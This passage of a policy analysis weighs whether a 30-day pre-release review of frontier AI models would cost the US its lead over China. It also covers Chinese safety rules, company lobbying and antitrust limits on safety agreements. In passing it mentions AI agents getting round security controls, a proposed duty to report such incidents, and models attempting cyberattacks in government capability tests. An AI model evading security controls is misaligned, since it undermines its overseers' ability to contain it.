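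- For hacking ability, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the best open-weight model, which is Chinese, six to seven months behind the closed frontier.

In late November, Tom's Hardware reported that the gap could grow to nine months, partly because the United States had made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips abroad. On these estimates, a 30-day delay is 11–16% of the lead.

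Whether American companies appear to lead in AI can depend on the test. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI at front-end coding, which means building the parts of a website that users see. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) said that the release had reset the AI race overnight. A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that American models were well ahead at hacking. Kimi K3 did not gain full control of the target in any of 41 hacking tasks, while the best American models did so in 20 on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the American models.

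Something similar happened with DeepSeek V4 Pro, which looked about two months behind on the tests DeepSeek chose to report and eight months behind on CAISI's. CAISI has a stake in the comparison because it is part of the US government, but it chose its tests before seeing the results and included some that were not public. For a debate about dangerous capabilities, its figure is more useful than a web design ranking.

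These estimates mostly compare release dates, which may understate the American lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* notes that Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models inside the company for months, while Chinese developers tend to rush theirs out. It therefore adds about two months to the American lead.

### Would a delay let China catch up?

A review before release delays customers' access to a model, but its developer can keep using it for research, and under Gottheimer's bill the National Security Agency would have it too. A 30-day review might cut the lead in released models from seven months to six, but it would barely change the lead in what each country can build.

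Even the lead in released models may not shrink. Chinese developers can learn from American models through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. ChinaTalk compares them to cyclists who save energy by riding close behind the leader. Chinese developers can also buy training data cheaply a few months after American companies paid full price, pick up published ideas, or steal secrets. If American models come out a month later, some of this help also arrives a month later.

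The size of this effect depends on how much of China's progress comes from following American companies. ChinaTalk cites an estimate by the think tank IFP that the leading American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as their Chinese rivals, which ought to give them a lead of about 13 months. IFP thinks distillation closes about half of that lead, though it had little evidence for this.

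Several leading Chinese companies deny that distillation explains their progress. If they are right, a one-month delay would shorten the lead in released models by the full month. Distillation may also be getting harder. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new defences have cut the amount of data that copiers collect by 90–99%, although it expects copiers to find ways round the defences.

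If those defences hold, Chinese companies would learn less from each American release, so delaying one would hold them back less. But IFP estimates that China would then fall further behind, which would make a month's delay matter less. A delay would hurt the United States most if China were close behind and relied little on American releases.

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, argue that people should instead ask what the gap would be if American companies slowed down. This matters most for rules that restrict development itself. ChinaTalk expects limits on computing power, or on using AI to automate AI research, to cost part of the American lead but probably not all of it. One reason is that each further step in capability takes several times more computing power, so giving up a fixed share costs less ground than it might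 seem.

IFP's figures also allow a rough estimate of how much lead a company would lose through the research commitment. A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, so if it gives a 13-month lead, each doubling is worth about three and a quarter months. If a company raised safety's share of its research computing power from 6% to a third, the share left for other work would fall from 94% to 67%, a loss of about half a doubling, or a little over a month and a half. The loss would occur only once if safety's share then stayed the same. The real figure could be lower, since some safety research also improves products, or higher if a company's lead depends on more than computing power.

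### How large a lead would be enough?

Dario Amodei has argued that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian rivals, chiefly China. By that standard, the United States could delay releases by a month. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, put the lead at six to nine months but concluded that "every month counts", as 80,000 Hours reports.

In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and getting no clear answer. Qian thinks the fear of losing to China has little to do with measured capabilities, because any sign of Chinese strength in another field can renew it. If no lead would be large enough, evidence about the size of the lead can't settle the argument.

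A more serious reason to care about a single month is that a small lead could grow into a very large one if AI soon speeds up AI research dramatically. But that argument concerns the models companies have in their laboratories, so it applies more to a freeze on internal use than to a delay before sale.

President Trump's view is closer to Sacks's. He told AI leaders that American companies could not risk slowing down because "whoever wins AI, wins", according to NDTV's *Despite Warnings Global AI Development Is Racing On*. The Associated Press reports that he also sees the industry as driving the stock market. In March 2026 the White House sent Congress a framework for AI legislation that covered children's safety, electricity costs, intellectual property, censorship and education. The Associated Press's summary of the framework mentions no duty to test frontier models.

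The administration has also opposed laws that would not delay the release of models. White House officials wrote on 12 February 2026 that they were "categorically opposed" to HB 286, Doug Fiefia's bill in Utah, Broadband Breakfast reported. The bill's safety plans, incident reports and right for whistleblowers to sue would not have delayed a release. Fear of losing a month to China is therefore a poor reason to oppose the bill, although an objection to separate state rules would still apply.

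Yet the same administration made Anthropic suspend its models in June. If officials can already hold up a model for weeks, a 30-day statutory limit might delay companies less than it seems, and they would at least know the limit in advance.

### Does China have rules of its own?

China already requires some checks before release. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) explains that since August 2023, developers of public-facing AI services that could influence public opinion have had to register their models and pass a security assessment. So an American review would not make American companies compete with Chinese rivals that can release whatever they like.

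The Chinese assessments mostly cover different dangers, though. A model must uphold "core socialist values", avoid discrimination and respect people's rights. Zhang and colleagues say that Chinese rules mainly address harmful content and security problems rather than catastrophic risks. A government framework discusses weapons and loss of control, but it isn't binding. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, pledged to assess their models before release. DeepSeek has reportedly tested for self-replication and hacking ability but not published the results.

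When UK AISI and CAISI asked the Chinese model Kimi K3 to carry out cyberattacks, its safeguards did not stop it from trying. A Chinese developer can evidently release a model that would not meet the standard that American advocates want.

This also limits what an American law can achieve. 80,000 Hours expects China to match any worrying American model about six months later, and many Chinese models are free to download. Epoch reported in October that, for about $1,000 per attack, China's GLM-5.3 could turn published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update. An American testing requirement would not prevent that ability from being available elsewhere.

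Required testing could give people time to prepare. If American testers discover a new hacking ability seven months before Chinese models have it, software companies can use those months to fix the weaknesses it exploits. The benefit depends on telling the right people, so a law that required tests but kept every result inside the company would waste much of the lead.

### Could an agreement cover China too?

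If both countries required similar tests, neither would gain by skipping them. Zhang and colleagues recommend that China require developers to test for catastrophic risks and maintain safety frameworks, and they see the EU, American states and China moving towards the same basic approach. Most of them work at Chinese universities, so the idea has support inside China, but their recommendation is not government policy.

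Verification would be hard because each government could see when the other country's companies released a model but could not easily tell how thoroughly they had tested it. Zhipu signed the international commitments at Seoul but had published no safety framework when Stelling and colleagues checked. A first agreement might therefore cover steps each side can confirm, such as publishing frameworks and warning each other about serious incidents, before the countries move on to shared tests.

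A country can also apply its rules to every model sold there, wherever the developer is based, as the EU's AI Act does. Under a similar American law, a Chinese company selling to American customers would face the same review as OpenAI. This approach is much weaker against open-weight models, because people can download them from servers abroad.

ChinaTalk argues that the United States could regulate without waiting for any agreement. The figures support this for a 30-day review, but much less for a law that stopped large training runs for a year, since China would keep the progress it made in that time.

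### What do incidents cost?

A company that avoids testing can still lose time. OpenAI's pauses after the 2026 incidents and its shelved October release probably delayed it at least as much as one 30-day review would have.

A serious accident could do more lasting damage by making customers and voters distrust the whole industry. In a September poll reported by the Associated Press, 64% of Americans already thought AI was developing too fast. Careful companies would suffer along with careless ones, which gives them another reason to want a rule for everyone.

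But weighing the delay against the accident makes sense only if the review would have prevented the accident, and a review before release would not have stopped the Hugging Face attack. That attack is a better argument for requiring companies to contain their agents, which need not delay a release.

### What have the companies asked for?

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to test for catastrophic dangers and keep the ability to shut their models down. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to the bill's author that it could slow innovation and drive engineers out of the state, and that Congress should regulate frontier AI instead. After legislators adopted some of Anthropic's suggestions, the company said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin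 Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

In August 2025, technology investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to support candidates who preferred one national policy to separate state laws. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The fund campaigned against Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, when he ran for Congress. Meta set up its own funds for state elections. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group that backs candidates who support AI safeguards.

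By September 2026, OpenAI was asking Congress to pass mandatory rules before it adjourned. Its requests included compulsory alignment tests before release and prompt written notice whenever a model gets round security controls (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). OpenAI called its support for Californian bills "reverse federalism", meaning that states would build a national standard for Congress to adopt later. It had also pushed to strengthen a Californian law that it first opposed.

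OpenAI wanted federal rules in both 2024 and 2026. But in 2024 Congress was not about to pass any, so asking for them was a safe way to oppose a state law. Supporting state bills that have a real chance of passing is riskier for the company, so it is better evidence that the company sincerely wants rules.

Companies can support safety rules and still resist restrictions that would hurt their business. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that in July, 25 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia but not Anthropic, signed a warning to the government against "premature restrictions" on open-weight models. They argued that such restrictions would let China dominate the field.

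Anthropic's position on state laws has also drawn criticism. In June it wrote that states should keep full authority to legislate "absent a strong federal law". According to CNA, Anthropic's October draft bill would override some state laws, including California's. The two positions are consistent if the draft is strong enough. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

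Other companies' main complaint is that state rules differ. Keith reported that Matt Schruers of the trade association CCIA cited online safety laws that require companies to check users' ages but restrict the personal data needed to do so. Schruers warned that some services might leave states where compliance becomes too difficult. That conflict is real, but it has nothing to do with testing frontier models. Replacing state laws with a federal one would take time. Neither Fiefia nor Alan Butler, who spoke alongside Schruers, expected a comprehensive federal law within a year.

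### Are companies asking for rules that suit them?

Stanciuc suggests that a company that asks for regulation usually has a particular kind in mind. Fixed costs favor large developers, and a law would also let OpenAI and Anthropic tell customers they meet a national standard.

A duty that prevents serious harm benefits the public even if it also benefits the company that proposed it. Legislators can learn more from what a proposal would have required of its sponsor than from the sponsor's motive. OpenAI's call for prompt notice when a model gets around security controls would have applied to its own agents in July, so it is hard to explain as pure self-interest. A proposal that let a company choose its own tests, thresholds and auditor would deserve more suspicion.

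Legislators can also ask which parts of a bill a company tries to remove. A company that praises independent testing in public but lobbies against giving testers access to its records shows which rules it expects to affect it. Public statements are easier to find than lobbying positions, so outsiders may overestimate how much companies agree with advocates of binding commitments.

### Could companies just agree on safety among themselves?

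If every developer were willing to wait provided its rivals did too, they could in principle sign a contract instead of asking for a law, but competition law makes this risky. The Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Five companies that agreed to hold back their best products for a month would be limiting what customers could buy, whatever their reasons.

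Under American antitrust law, companies that agree to limit competition can't always defend the agreement on safety grounds. In the 1970s, an American engineers' association stopped its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1978 because companies can't justify such an agreement by claiming that competition itself is harmful. Courts could reject the same argument from AI developers who agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous.

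Antitrust regulators have good reason to be suspicious of safety agreements between competitors. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of using a joint research programme on pollution controls to delay installing them. The companies settled without admitting the accusation. AI developers could similarly misuse a safety agreement, for example by agreeing that none would adopt an expensive safeguard until all did.

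The antitrust risk depends on what companies agree to do. Sharing a method for testing whether models help with pathogens is unlikely to cause legal problems, and the Frontier Model Forum exists partly for this kind of cooperation. A common minimum standard for tests is probably lawful if it is open to every developer and doesn't exclude competitors unfairly. Fixing release dates, dividing up customers or jointly limiting output would be much riskier. A company worried about a particular plan can ask the Justice Department whether it would sue, but private parties could still sue regardless of the answer.

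The White House accord of September 2026 mostly avoids the problem because its four layers concern each company's internal controls and don't limit what it sells. Trump's support alone would not have made an unlawful agreement lawful.

A statute would largely remove the antitrust problem. If Congress ordered every developer to wait 30 days, they would be obeying the law and would not need to agree with one another. Companies may lobby for such a law together, because American law generally protects joint efforts to persuade the government. Congress could instead pass a narrow exemption that let companies coordinate on safety, with a regulator approving each agreement. These agreements could be changed more quickly than a statute, but the regulator would have to make sure that companies were not using safety as an excuse to avoid competing.
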